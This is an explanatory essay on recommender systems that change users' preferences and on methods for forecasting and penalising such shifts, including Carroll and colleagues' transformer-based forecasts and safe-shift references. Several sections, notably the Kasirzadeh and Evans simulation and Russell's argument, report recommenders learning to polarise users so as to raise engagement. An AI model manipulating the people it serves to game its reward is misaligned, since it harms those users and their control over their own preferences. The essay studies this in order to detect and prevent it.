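# Estimating and penalising preference change caused by AI systems, and why meta-preferences matter

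## How a system built to satisfy preferences can end up changing them

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, news articles or products to show a person. Its designers want it to serve the user's preferences, meaning what the user likes or would choose. But the items it shows can also change those preferences. Someone who gets a month of running videos may end the month caring more about running, and will then be easier to please with running videos. A system can therefore score well at satisfying preferences either by finding items that suit the user or by changing the user's preferences to suit its items. Chatbots raise the same problem because they adapt to the people who talk with them, although most of the theory was developed for recommenders. The main methods for predicting and limiting such changes date from 2020 to 2024 and are still at an early stage.

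### The recommender's loop

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the interaction between system and user as a loop. The system shows a short list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The user's internal state, including their preferences, then changes slightly before they see the next slate. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose each new slate based on the previous slates and choices.

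Carroll and colleagues model a user's preferences at a given time as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a list of the same length, x. The item's value to the user is u·x, the sum of the products of the matching entries of the two lists. With two features, sport and politics, a user with u = (0.8, 0.2) values a pure sport item at 0.8 and a pure politics item at 0.2. If several weeks of slates move u to (0.3, 0.9), the user will prefer the politics item, though neither item has changed. The software never observes u, only the slates and the user's choices.

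The software observes engagement and learns to increase it. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, use the word for responses such as clicks, likes, shares and purchases, and cite clickbait as proof that an item can get clicks without being good. Platforms have a commercial reason to care about engagement because they can sell advertising space against it (*Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 2025). Engagement metrics also don't detect preference change. Carroll and colleagues observe that if a system completely overwrote a user's preferences and the user kept clicking, the metric would record a success.

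A system's tendency to change preferences depends heavily on how far ahead it is trained to maximise reward. A myopic system maximises only the reward of the next step. A long-horizon system maximises the total over many steps, usually through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It can therefore learn to show a slate that earns few clicks today but makes the user click more next week. A myopic system gives no weight to those later clicks. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described long-horizon training as a growing trend and cited work by YouTube and Meta, but this may have changed since.

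### Telling a preference from its neighbours

A user can click on more political articles without becoming more interested in politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both students, yet an article on federal politics will probably interest only Alice.

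Changes in belief or mood can also change behaviour without changing preferences. A person who learns that a food causes migraines may stop ordering it but like the taste as much as ever, and a bad day can make comedy more attractive for one evening. Carroll and colleagues treat behaviour, mood, belief and preference as separate things that a recommender can affect. They admit that their notion of preference is still rather thin, since it covers whatever drives a person's choice in the moment and not what that person wants over the long term.

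Researchers can ask people about their preferences (stated preferences) or infer them from behaviour (revealed preferences). Platforms mostly infer them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call it a mistake to assume that behaviour shows what users want, and take the regret many users feel about their time online as a sign of this. A more basic obstacle is that behaviour alone cannot identify the preferences of an irrational agent, a result reported in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities* (2022). For example, nightly snacking is equally consistent with loving snacks and with preferring not to snack but repeatedly giving in.

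Asking people what they prefer also has problems. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers collected people's views and then secretly altered the answers. Many participants shifted their views to match the altered answers. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system which learns preferences also changes them, and that an observer cannot tell whether the system serves its users very well or has changed their preferences until its service looks good.

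### An incentive, and a loop that needs none

A recommender can come to shift preferences when doing so increases its reward, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons: the platform may hold more content for one taste than for another, and a strong taste produces more engagement than a lukewarm one. The slides for their talk on this work use sensationalised news and dry journalism as the two extremes. If people who love sensational news click more over a year, then a system that maximises the year's clicks gets more reward by giving more users that taste. Nobody at the company has to intend this. It follows from the objective if the system can affect tastes and is trained well enough to find the effect.

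Preferences can also shift through a feedback loop, even when the system isn't rewarded for shifting them. The system shows the user what they seem to like. People tend to warm to what they see often, so the user likes it more, clicks on it more, and is shown more of it. Ashton and Franklin also describe popularity bias, in which items that many people have clicked on are shown to more people, who click on them in turn, and different users' recommendations become more alike. These effects occur as readily with a myopic system as with a long-horizon one, so much of the change would remain even if shortening the horizon removed the reward for changing people.

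The best-known statement of the problem is in *Human Compatible* (2019), where the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered an algorithm that maximises the probability of a click. He wrote that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to learn what the user likes. People with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on, he argued, so the algorithm moves people towards the extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

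Russell was arguing about what a maximiser would do, and he did not measure it on any platform. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), a video interview, he said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that the data that could settle the matter are inaccessible inside the social media companies. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), posted on a forum for the effective altruism movement, zdgroff agreed that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that systems at the time did. zdgroff argued that any gain to a platform from more predictable users would be hard to distinguish from noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

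A commenter there, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. Extreme political content gets clicks now, so a click-maximiser shows it, and the people who see it become more extreme. This creates the feedback loop without the system steering anyone. The two explanations predict much the same feed, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. reallyeli sketched a test in which the algorithm chooses between an item that many people will click on and one that fewer will click on but that polarises those who do. A system that maximises only the next click would always choose the popular item. The test is good in principle, though reallyeli was not sure that natural examples of the polarising item exist.

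The doubt about whether these systems change people's preferences or only their information is harder to dismiss. zdgroff pointed out that introducing someone to a new video channel makes them more likely to click on it later without changing what they want. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought the line between information and preferences was thin, and asked whether people divided over abortion differ in their information or their preferences.

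### Two early simulations

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind simulated the feedback loop between a recommender and a user's interests in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). The simulated user started with an interest score for each of 100 items, drawn at random between −1 and 1. At every step the recommender showed five items, and the user clicked on each with a probability that rose with its score (a score of 0 meant an even chance). A click moved the item's score by δ, an amount fixed for each item and at most 0.01 in size, and not clicking moved it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The team ran the 5,000-step simulation 30 times and measured how far the scores moved from their starting values.

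They compared five recommenders. One picked items at random. An "oracle" knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five items. Two standard learning algorithms, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound, estimated interest from past clicks while still trying less familiar items. The "optimal oracle" ignored current interest and showed the items with the largest δ, where interest would change fastest. Scores changed most under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, upper confidence bound and, far behind, random choice. Under every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five.

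The plain oracle and the two learning algorithms matter most here because they select only for what the user will click on now, yet they still narrowed the user's interests. Drift was generally faster when recommendations were more accurate, but a little random noise in the oracle's rankings sped it up by surfacing faster-moving items, and only larger amounts slowed it down. A steady supply of new items stopped the drift for the random recommender and both learning algorithms (Thompson sampling needed the fastest supply), but not for either oracle.

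Much of this result follows from the assumptions. Where δ is positive, a click raises interest, which makes another click more likely, and Jiang and colleagues prove that under mild conditions interest in an item goes to an extreme if the item is shown indefinitely. The recommender can change how fast this happens, but can prevent it only by no longer showing the item. Their claim that every score in their simulation diverges in this way looks too strong, because the range from which they drew δ includes negative values, and for those items a click lowers interest and pulls the score back towards the middle. They also treated items and users as independent of one another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this contradicts collaborative filtering, a common method that predicts one person's taste from the tastes of similar people. Jiang and colleagues had listed the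 same assumption as a limitation.

The optimal oracle in that simulation was given the values of δ, so it didn't have to discover that changing the user was advantageous. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a long-horizon learner would discover this by itself. Their recommender made 30 political recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. Each simulated user consisted of three click probabilities, one per source. The "strong left" user began at 0.4 for left-wing items and 0.1 for the others. There were also a moderate left user, a centrist, and moderate and strong right users who mirrored those on the left. Preferences changed by a single rule. When a user with a political leaning saw an item from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's items rose, up to a maximum of 0.75. The rule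 follows field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

The rule creates an incentive to show the strong left user some right-wing items first. If the system shows this user 30 left-wing items at a constant click rate of 0.4, it gets 12 clicks on average. Suppose eight right-wing items were enough to raise the rate for left-wing items to its ceiling of 0.75. Those eight would get 0.8 clicks on average and the remaining 22, all left-wing, would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A myopic system would compare only the immediate rates of 0.4 and 0.1, so it would never show this user a right-wing item once it had learned the user's leaning.

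The learner was a basic form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation, and it found the strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans evaluated the trained policy over 10,000 episodes with each of the five users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of an episode gauging their preferences with left-wing and centrist items. It then showed them mainly right-wing items in the second quarter and, once they had become more partisan, left-wing items for the second half. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist, whose preferences the rule didn't change, got items that matched their original preferences. The same pattern appeared with four users absent from training, and again when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system.

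A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as much total engagement as the polarising policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept settling on the polarising policy although milder ones did about equally well. The result could equally be encouraging, since it suggests that a ban on polarising users would reduce engagement only slightly in this simulation. The comparison is imperfect, because the random phase happens to show some users items that oppose their views, which polarises them slightly.

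Experiments with simulated users can show that a system has an incentive to change preferences. Given an objective and a rule for how preferences change, they test whether changing the user increases reward and whether a learning algorithm learns to do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans separate these two questions. They call tampering "learnable" if a system can affect the user's preferences and would gain reward by doing so, and say that a system "exploits" tampering only if its policy differs from the one it would have learned had recommendations left preferences unchanged. Their experiment demonstrates exploitation for one algorithm in one simulated environment. The algorithm was basic Q-learning, which they chose because it provably converges towards the best policy. The neural-network versions used in industry have no such guarantee.

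Simulations can't establish whether deployed systems act on the incentive, because that depends on real people and real training runs. Researchers write the rule by which the simulated user changes, and may write it so that the effect appears. Carroll and colleagues say they set up their simulated environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The simulated users are also unusually passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) contrasts the users in earlier models, who consume and absorb whatever they get, with users who cut back, and cites surveys in which people report choosing strategically what to consume. If opinions drift back to a baseline once exposure falls, as one psychological account holds, the long-run effect could be much smaller than in the simulations.

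A designer who wants to address a system's incentive to change users' preferences must first forecast how a new policy would change users before any of them encounter it, then choose a set of safe changes against which to judge the forecast. The designer can then penalise other changes during training or remove the incentive from the objective, an approach that began with work on hidden incentives by David Krueger and colleagues in 2020. Neither method settles whose evaluation counts when a person's earlier and later preferences disagree, a question to which Russell told the World Economic Forum there is no good answer. The designer also can't forbid all change, because, as Russell said, reading a newspaper changes people, and so do universities and cults. Someone must decide which changes are welcome, perhaps by consulting people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their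 own preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) expresses a limit on the size and speed of a system's influence as a meta-preference. The forecasts and safeguards then need testing on people.

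## Forecasting how a new system would change its users' preferences

A company could deploy a new recommender to see how it changes users' preferences, but it would learn this only after the preferences had changed. Carroll and colleagues propose forecasting the change from the company's existing records of the slates its earlier recommenders showed and the items users picked. They presented a first version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), at the RecSys conference and the full method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022.

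Before Carroll and colleagues' work, researchers studied how recommenders change users' preferences by analysing fixed logs, experimenting on live users, or building simulations with a hand-written rule for how users change, as Jiang and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Evans did. Logs contain no data on a recommender that has never run, experiments expose people to the effect before anyone knows its size, and a hand-written rule may be wrong. Carroll and colleagues also simulate users, but they learn the rule from logs.

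### From preferences to choices

Inferring preferences from clicks requires a choice model, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item on a slate. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model, which is standard in economics. It gives each item x a weight of exp(β u·x), where u·x is the item's value to the user. The probability of picking an item is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all items on the slate. The number β measures how consistently people act on their preferences. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at a very high β they nearly always pick the item they value most.

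For example, suppose a user values a politics item at 1 and a sport item at 0, and β is 1. The weights are 2.72 and 1, so the user picks politics with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 0.73. In the experiments, a slate is a mixture of content types instead of a short list, so Carroll and colleagues also multiply each weight by that type's share of the slate. They require users to always pick something, but note that adding a "pick nothing" option to every slate would remove this restriction.

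### Tracking preferences that nobody observes

The user's internal state at step t, z_t, consists of their preferences, u_t, and whatever else affects their later behaviour, such as their expectations about what the feed will show. The next state depends on the current state and the slate the user has just seen.

Statisticians call this setup a hidden Markov model. A hidden state changes from step to step, each new state depends only on the one before it, and each state produces an observation, here a click. The textbook version applies the same rule of change at every step, but here the rule depends on the slate, which the recommender picks based on the whole history. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a "non-homogeneous" version, in which the rule can differ at every step.

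If a designer knew the rule, standard methods would give exact forecasts. The designer would start with a probability for each possible state. After each click, they would multiply each state's probability by the chance that a user in that state would have made that click, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Between clicks, they would move probability from state to state according to the rule for the slate shown. After the last recorded click, they would keep moving probability in this way, using the slates that the new policy would show. The records could come from a different recommender, provided the designer knew both policies.

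As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user is equally likely to prefer politics or sport. Shown a slate with one item of each, the user picks the preferred one with probability 0.73. If the user picks politics, the estimated probability that they prefer politics rises from 0.5 to 0.73, because a politics-lover makes that choice with probability 0.73 and a sport-lover with probability 0.27.

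Suppose the new recommender would show only politics, and each slate converts 10% of the remaining sport-lovers. After ten slates, the probability that the user still prefers sport is 0.27 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.09, so the probability that they prefer politics has risen from 0.73 to about 0.91. The user's clicks would change much less. The chance of picking politics from an even slate would rise only from 0.61 to 0.69, because even a committed politics-lover picks sport 27% of the time.

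### Learning the rule from past records

No company knows the rule by which its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues train a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to forecast those preferences approximately. The transformer takes a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each possible value of u at the next step.

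The software uses the choice model to turn this belief into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. For each item, it multiplies the probability of each possible preference by the probability that someone with that preference would pick the item, then adds up the results. Training compares these predictions with the pick recorded in the log and adjusts the network to make that pick more probable. In the illustration, the network should output a belief of 0.73 in politics after one politics click, which the choice model converts into a 0.61 chance of another politics click from an even slate.

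To predict choices well across many different histories, the network has to capture how slates change what people pick next, so it implicitly learns how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer could skip the choice model and predict behaviour directly, but would then have no estimate of preferences. The network's belief about a user's preferences can also have several peaks, which it needs to represent a user who probably loves either politics or sport and is unlikely to be lukewarm about both.

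### Running simulated users forward

The trained network predicts one step ahead. To forecast further, Carroll and colleagues use it to simulate the user's future under the new policy, in a procedure they call Algorithm 1:

1. The network takes the user's recorded slates and choices and outputs a belief about their next preferences.
2. The new policy picks the next slate, given the same history.
3. The choice model converts the belief and the slate into choice probabilities, and the software draws one choice at random.
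4. The software adds the slate and the simulated choice to the history as if they had happened, then returns to the first step until it reaches the chosen horizon.

The software repeats the whole run many times and averages the beliefs at each step to get the forecast for one user. The runs differ because the simulated choices differ. If the first simulated click is on sport, the run continues with a history that makes a love of sport more likely, and the new policy responds to that history with different slates. Aggregating the forecasts over users gives the forecast for the population. Without any records, the software simulates the first slate and choice as well, and forecasts how a typical new user would change.

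Because each simulated choice becomes part of the input to the next prediction, errors can accumulate. If the choice model slightly overestimates users' interest in politics, the simulated histories will contain too many politics clicks, and a policy that responds to clicks will show more politics than it would to real users.

### Replaying the past under another policy

A forward forecast starts from the preferences users have after using earlier recommenders. If an old system pushed many people to an extreme and a new one would keep them there, the forecast will show little change and the new system will look harmless. Carroll and colleagues ask what such users' preferences would have been if another policy had served them from the start, and call these counterfactual preferences. Penalised training needs them too, because it compares a user's preferences with those that a safer policy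 would have produced.

Estimating them takes two more networks. One works backwards, using a user's later slates and choices to produce a belief about their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues train it to predict the user's first choice from the later ones, then use Bayes' rule to incorporate the first choice itself. The other network forecasts forwards as before, but also takes the belief about initial preferences as an input. It learns by reconstructing users' recorded histories, because no log shows the same person using two different recommenders from the same starting point. Algorithm 2 combines the two networks by inferring the initial preferences from the record, then running Algorithm 1 from an empty history under the alternative policy.

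Extending the invented example shows the difference. Another user, with the same even prior odds, has already seen ten politics-only slates, each of which converts 10% of sport-lovers. The user then picks politics from an even slate, which brings the probability that they now prefer politics to about 0.93. But converted sport-lovers also pick politics, so the click is weak evidence of the user's initial preference, and the probability that they preferred politics at the start rises only from 0.50 to about 0.56. If even slates leave preferences unchanged, a forward forecast for a recommender that shows only even slates stays at 0.93 and shows no effect. The replay gives 0.56, and the gap between the two is the estimated effect of the politics-only slates.

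The replay carries over a belief about the user's initial preferences but not about the rest of their initial state, which exact inference would also recover. Carroll and colleagues expect this omission to reduce accuracy. They also did not run the full Algorithm 2. The alternative policy in their experiments was a random recommender that always shows the same mixture of content, so they could train the network to output the counterfactual beliefs directly, without simulating any choices. Their experiments therefore don't test a replay in which the alternative policy reacts to what the user picks.

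### Tests on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the forecasts on simulated users because they could compare the estimates with true preferences only in simulation. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, divided into 36 bins of ten degrees, so that an item's value depended on the angle between it and the user's preference. Users' initial preferences clustered around 130 degrees, then drifted towards preferences that the users expected the feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory of chosen preferences that Douglas Bernheim and colleagues published in 2021. The network received only slates and choices from 10,000 interaction sequences of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation.

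Carroll and colleagues compared the network mainly with exact inference, which used the true rule of change and so gave the best possible estimates. The network predicted users' next preferences about as well. It also did about as well when they gave it a moderately wrong choice model, in which β varied across the circle in the wrong way, but larger errors in the choice model worsened its results.

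This test also offers a way to detect a bad choice model. When the choice model was less accurate, the network predicted the validation users' choices less well. A real platform could measure this drop because it can observe users' choices, even though it can't observe their preferences. A designer could therefore try several choice models and keep the one that gives the best predictions.

Carroll and colleagues next tested a forecast for a policy that had not produced the training data. They used the random recommender, which they treat as an approximation to how preferences would change without steering. They ran Algorithm 1 without any past records to simulate 1,000 sequences, which closely resembled the actual drift of 1,000 users under that recommender.

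This test was easier than it sounds. Half of the 7,500 training sequences came from a recommender that showed the random recommender's standard slate 80% of the time. If it chose slates independently at each step, about 11% of those sequences, or roughly 400, showed the standard slate ten times in a row. The network was never trained on the random recommender itself, but its training data probably included hundreds of histories identical to the ones that recommender would produce. Carroll and colleagues chose this overlap deliberately, to represent a platform that has already run something close to the policy being evaluated.

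The estimates were less accurate for a long-horizon recommender trained for engagement directly on the simulated users. The items users picked were worth 7.49 in total by their preferences at the time, but the learned model estimated 5.58. The error was larger when the items were valued by the preferences the same users would have had under the random recommender. Their value was then −1.09, but the model estimated 2.05. The estimates therefore greatly understated how far this recommender had moved people from where they would otherwise have been, and this is the kind of recommender a designer would most want to detect. They still ranked it below a recommender trained to avoid such shifts, so they could be good enough for choosing between policies even if they are poor measures of the size of the harm.

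Carroll and colleagues also tested the counterfactual network separately, comparing its predictions with users' true histories under the random recommender. It did somewhat worse than the other networks. They suggest this is because the belief about initial preferences is only approximate and because the network had to predict changes under a policy other than the one in its data. They also expect real people to be harder to forecast than their simulated users, because real preferences change partly through beliefs about the world, and a network might need far more varied data to learn this.

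### What clicks leave undetermined

The choice model is the method's most important assumption, and Carroll and colleagues argue that something like it is almost unavoidable. Some algorithms, of which Baum-Welch is the best known, can jointly learn how a hidden Markov model's state changes and how that state produces observations. But they say Baum-Welch requires the designer to know how many dimensions the hidden state has and assumes that the state changes linearly, and neither condition is likely to hold for people. They therefore fix the choice model and learn the rest. They point out that this still assumes less than the earlier simulations, which specified the whole rule of change in advance.

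Clicks alone don't establish what users prefer. Suppose users shown an even slate of politics and sport pick politics 73% of the time. They might all prefer politics and pick their preferred item with probability 0.73, or 79% of them might prefer politics, with everyone picking their preferred item with probability 0.9. If preferences were fixed, repeated choices would separate the two cases, because in the second a minority would keep picking sport. If preferences drift, repeated choices are much weaker evidence, because a run of sport clicks followed by politics clicks could come from a changed preference or from inconsistent choice.

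Users' choices can leave their preferences ambiguous even when the choice model is right. A population split evenly between politics-lovers and sport-lovers picks politics half the time from an even slate, and so does a population in which nobody cares about either. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can predict exactly the same choices, so the correct belief may be impossible to identify. They did not find this a problem in their experiments, which they attribute to requiring the network's beliefs to have a smooth shape with few peaks. That shape suited their simulated users but may not suit real ones. Checking predictions against held-out choices would not reveal a wrong belief, because both beliefs predict those choices equally well, even though the two populations could react very differently to a month of politics-only slates.

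Later work has partly relaxed the assumption. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) presents a method for learning the choice model from data along with users' preferences. The method assumes that a user picks the item with the highest appeal at the moment of choice, where appeal is the item's stable value to the user plus a random error. Each choice model then corresponds to a different error distribution. The logit model assumes the Gumbel distribution, which has a particular bell-like shape. Krause and Oosterhuis instead build the distribution from several adjustable curves and fit it to the observed choices.

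They illustrate why the shape matters with two items valued at 3 and 1. The logit model and the rival exponomial model both predict that the user will pick the better item 88.1% of the time. When a third item valued at 2 joins the slate, both predict that the user will pick it 24.5% of the time, but they differ in how much of that share comes from each of the original items. The logit model takes the same proportion from each and leaves the weakest item with 9.0%, while the exponomial model leaves it with 5.3%. An analyst who used the wrong model would misjudge how much people like the weakest item, or how their choices would change with a different slate.

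In Krause and Oosterhuis's main experiment, 500 simulated users each made up to 500 choices from random slates of four items. All three choice models ranked items almost perfectly whatever the shape of the true errors, scoring at least 0.996 out of 1, but the accuracy of their predicted probabilities varied widely. Krause and Oosterhuis measured the mismatch between predicted and true probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. When users followed the logit model, the divergence was 0.028 for the logit model, 0.085 for the learned model and 7.952 for the exponomial model. When users followed a distribution that matched neither standard model, the learned model did best, at 0.337, compared with 0.625 for the exponomial and 1.108 for the logit.

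Accurate probabilities matter more for forecasting preference change than for ordinary recommendation. A recommender that only has to put the best item first can tolerate a wrong choice model, but Algorithm 1 draws simulated choices from the probabilities and builds the next steps on them. The learned choice model doesn't solve Carroll and colleagues' problem because Krause and Oosterhuis assumed that preferences stay fixed. They also assumed that the random errors are independent and that the analyst knows everything on each slate. Few real users supply 500 choices, and Krause and Oosterhuis note that methods like theirs usually need more data than models with a fixed formula.

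Assumed rules are still common. The shopping recommender in *IncVNM* (2026) assumes that a user likes each product they click at least as much as the ones they click later. This is reasonable for someone comparing products before a purchase, but it would misrepresent the preferences of a user who works down the page from the top.

### Policies unlike those in the records

A new policy can produce histories that no user in the training data has had, and the network then has to extrapolate. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms will have logs from many different policies, which would reduce the need to extrapolate. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) states a similar requirement for a related problem, in which some user features become more or less common than they were in the recommender's data. The data before and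 after the change must overlap for the fitted model to be evaluated under the new conditions. The paper also assumes that the mechanism producing preferences stays the same when the recommender is deployed. Someone forecasting preference change can only hope that the rule by which preferences change stays the same, since the preferences themselves may not.

Heavy personalisation makes this problem worse. If a user sees only politics, and the choice model assumes the user always picks an item, the clicks give no information about whether the user would prefer sport. A platform that has shown each person a narrow range of content for years may therefore have an enormous log that is nearly useless for predicting the effects of a broader feed.

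Platforms can gather better data by randomly varying what they show. Otherwise, the recommender shows people what it expects them to like, and an analyst can't easily tell whether they chose an item because they liked it or because it was put in front of them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used random variation from Netflix's exploration experiments to estimate choice models, then simulated what people would choose from different catalogues. These simulations are close to the forecasts Carroll and colleagues want, but they concern choices and engagement. To forecast induced preference shifts, an analyst would also need to vary long sequences of slates, because the effect builds up over many steps.

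### Rules of change taken from psychology

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes two ways to model how users' preferences change. Researchers can learn the rule for these changes from data, as Carroll and colleagues do, or take it from existing theories of how people change. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues use theory, writing update rules for three effects from experimental psychology. They represent users and items as Carroll and colleagues do, and use a number γ between 0 and 1 for the strength of each effect.

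The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The rule for this effect moves the user's preferences a fraction γ of the way towards each item shown, whether or not the user enjoyed it. With γ = 0.1, ten showings of the same item close about 65% of the gap. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people saw pictures of invented products, and each extra showing raised a product's attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain fell to 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity.

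Operant conditioning is learning from reward and disappointment. The corresponding rule compares the user's enjoyment of an item with a running average of past enjoyment. The user's preferences move towards the item if it is better than expected and away from it if it is worse, and they move further when the surprise is larger.

Hedonic adaptation is the return of satisfaction to a usual level after a change. Here the rule moves preferences a fraction γ of the way back to a fixed baseline at each step, whatever the recommender shows. The supporting experiments cover short periods. In one, people's enjoyment of a song fell 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in.

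These rules lead to very different forecasts for the same recommender. Curmei and colleagues simulated a "greedy" recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted rating. Under mere exposure, the user's preferences settle on an item that the recommender shows repeatedly. Under operant conditioning, they rise and fall in cycles. The user enjoys an item more than expected and comes to like it more, but the user's expectations rise to match, and after a slight disappointment the liking starts to decline. The recommender keeps showing the same item until the user is bored and has almost no preferences left, and then the cycle restarts with another item. Under pure hedonic adaptation, the choice of recommender makes no difference in the long run.

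A platform could look for these patterns in its own data. Steady ratings while the content changes would be evidence for mere exposure, and regular swings in ratings would be evidence for operant conditioning. Curmei and colleagues did not run this test, and they don't claim their rules fit real recommendation data. They also know of no psychological evidence for the swings, which might mean that recommenders are a new kind of stimulus or that the formula for operant conditioning is wrong.

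Curmei and colleagues use the same approach to criticise other models. They object that Carroll and colleagues took their simulated users from a theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether people behave that way when using a recommender. This weakens the estimation results less than it might seem, because the network is never given the rule and could in principle learn a different one. But Carroll and colleagues showed it learning only one kind of change. A test on users who follow the three psychological rules would be more convincing, especially for operant conditioning, where the effect of a slate depends on how satisfying earlier slates were. Curmei and colleagues also find it implausible that interest in a type of content grows without limit, as Jiang and colleagues' model predicts, and prove that preferences stay bounded under all three of their own rules.

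One of their simulations shows why a designer should forecast preferences as well as the usual performance measures. It tests a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's preferences have just moved, which keeps them moving that way. This recommender does worse than a standard one if preferences are fixed, but if they shift through mere exposure, it achieves both higher engagement and more varied consumption, which platforms commonly measure and want. Neither measure would reveal that the recommender gets these results by changing people's preferences, as it is designed to do.

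Other theories differ on how an item affects a user who dislikes it. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) uses a model of biased assimilation, in which people interpret new material to fit what they already think. In this model, an item's effect on a user depends on how much they like it, whereas under the mere-exposure rule even a disliked item pulls them towards it. A forecast of what happens when a recommender shows people more opposing political views could depend entirely on which theory is more accurate.

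A designer who adopts one of these rules still has to estimate its strength from data. Curmei and colleagues warn that this is hard when the platform also learns its description of the items from user ratings, because drift in the users can distort that description. Mathematicians have begun to study a simplified version of the problem. *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (2024) and *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) concern systems in which each measurement is the product of a hidden state and an input, and the 2026 paper gives changing user preferences as an example. A rating has this form because it is the product of the user's preferences and the features of the item shown. The 2026 paper studies learning such a system from a single sequence of inputs and outputs, which for a recommender would mean one user's history.

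Two other papers model how preferences form through experience. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) presents a probabilistic model in which past choices reinforce later ones, gives methods for fitting it to data, and suggests using it as an interpretable component of recommenders. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) considers a consumer who is unsure of her preferences and learns them from what a provider offers her. Varied offerings let her find out what she likes, but if the same features always appear together, she can't tell which ones she enjoys and may keep a mistaken belief about her taste.

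This complicates Carroll and colleagues' method. If a feed starts to include jazz and a user begins to pick it, the network will register a shift towards jazz, whether the recommender gave the user a new taste or let them discover music they would have liked all along.

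## Choosing which changes to treat as safe

Suppose a forecast shows that a new recommender would raise the average user's interest in politics from 0.5 to 0.9 within a year. The users might become better-informed citizens, or the feed might draw them into partisan quarrels they would have been happier without. The forecast would be the same in both cases, so a designer needs a separate standard to judge the change. There is no agreed definition of a harmful change in preferences.

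Carroll and colleagues therefore list some changes they trust, which they call safe shifts, instead of trying to define harm. They then measure how far a recommender's effect departs from these shifts. A large departure is a reason to investigate the recommender further. They reason that "we don't know what good shifts are", but that things shouldn't go too badly if preferences stay close to a trusted path.

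"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" proposes two reference points for judging which preference changes are safe. The first is the user's initial preferences, so every later change counts as a departure. The paper calls this very crude, because people's tastes change all the time without a recommender steering them.

The second reference, natural preference shifts, allows for such changes because it is based on how preferences would develop without the system's interference. The ideal is a user who has direct access to all content, can take all of it in, and so has full control over how their tastes develop. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so Carroll and colleagues substitute one who receives random slates. A random recommender doesn't respond to what the user does, so it can't steer them, and its slates don't give a slanted impression of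 what the platform contains. A user's natural preferences are the ones they would have had under this recommender.

### The distance D

To measure a departure, Carroll and colleagues take the items that users pick under the recommender they are judging and value each item twice, once by the induced preferences and once by the safe ones. They add up the expected differences over all steps:

D = Σ E[x_t·u_t − x_t·v_t]

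Here x_t is the item picked at step t, u_t is the user's induced preferences, and v_t is the preferences they would have under the reference.

Suppose the induced preferences are 0.9 for politics and 0.1 for sport, and the safe ones are 0.5 for each. A politics item is worth 0.9 to the user as they are and 0.5 to the user as they would have been, so it adds 0.4 to D. A sport item adds 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.4.

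The total depends on what the recommender shows. If it shows only politics for ten steps, D is 4.0. If it shows even slates and the user picks according to the logit model with β = 1, they pick politics about 69% of the time and D is about 1.5. If it shows only sport, D is −4.0. The user's preferences are equally far from the safe ones in all three cases, but the sport-only recommender scores better than one that changed nothing.

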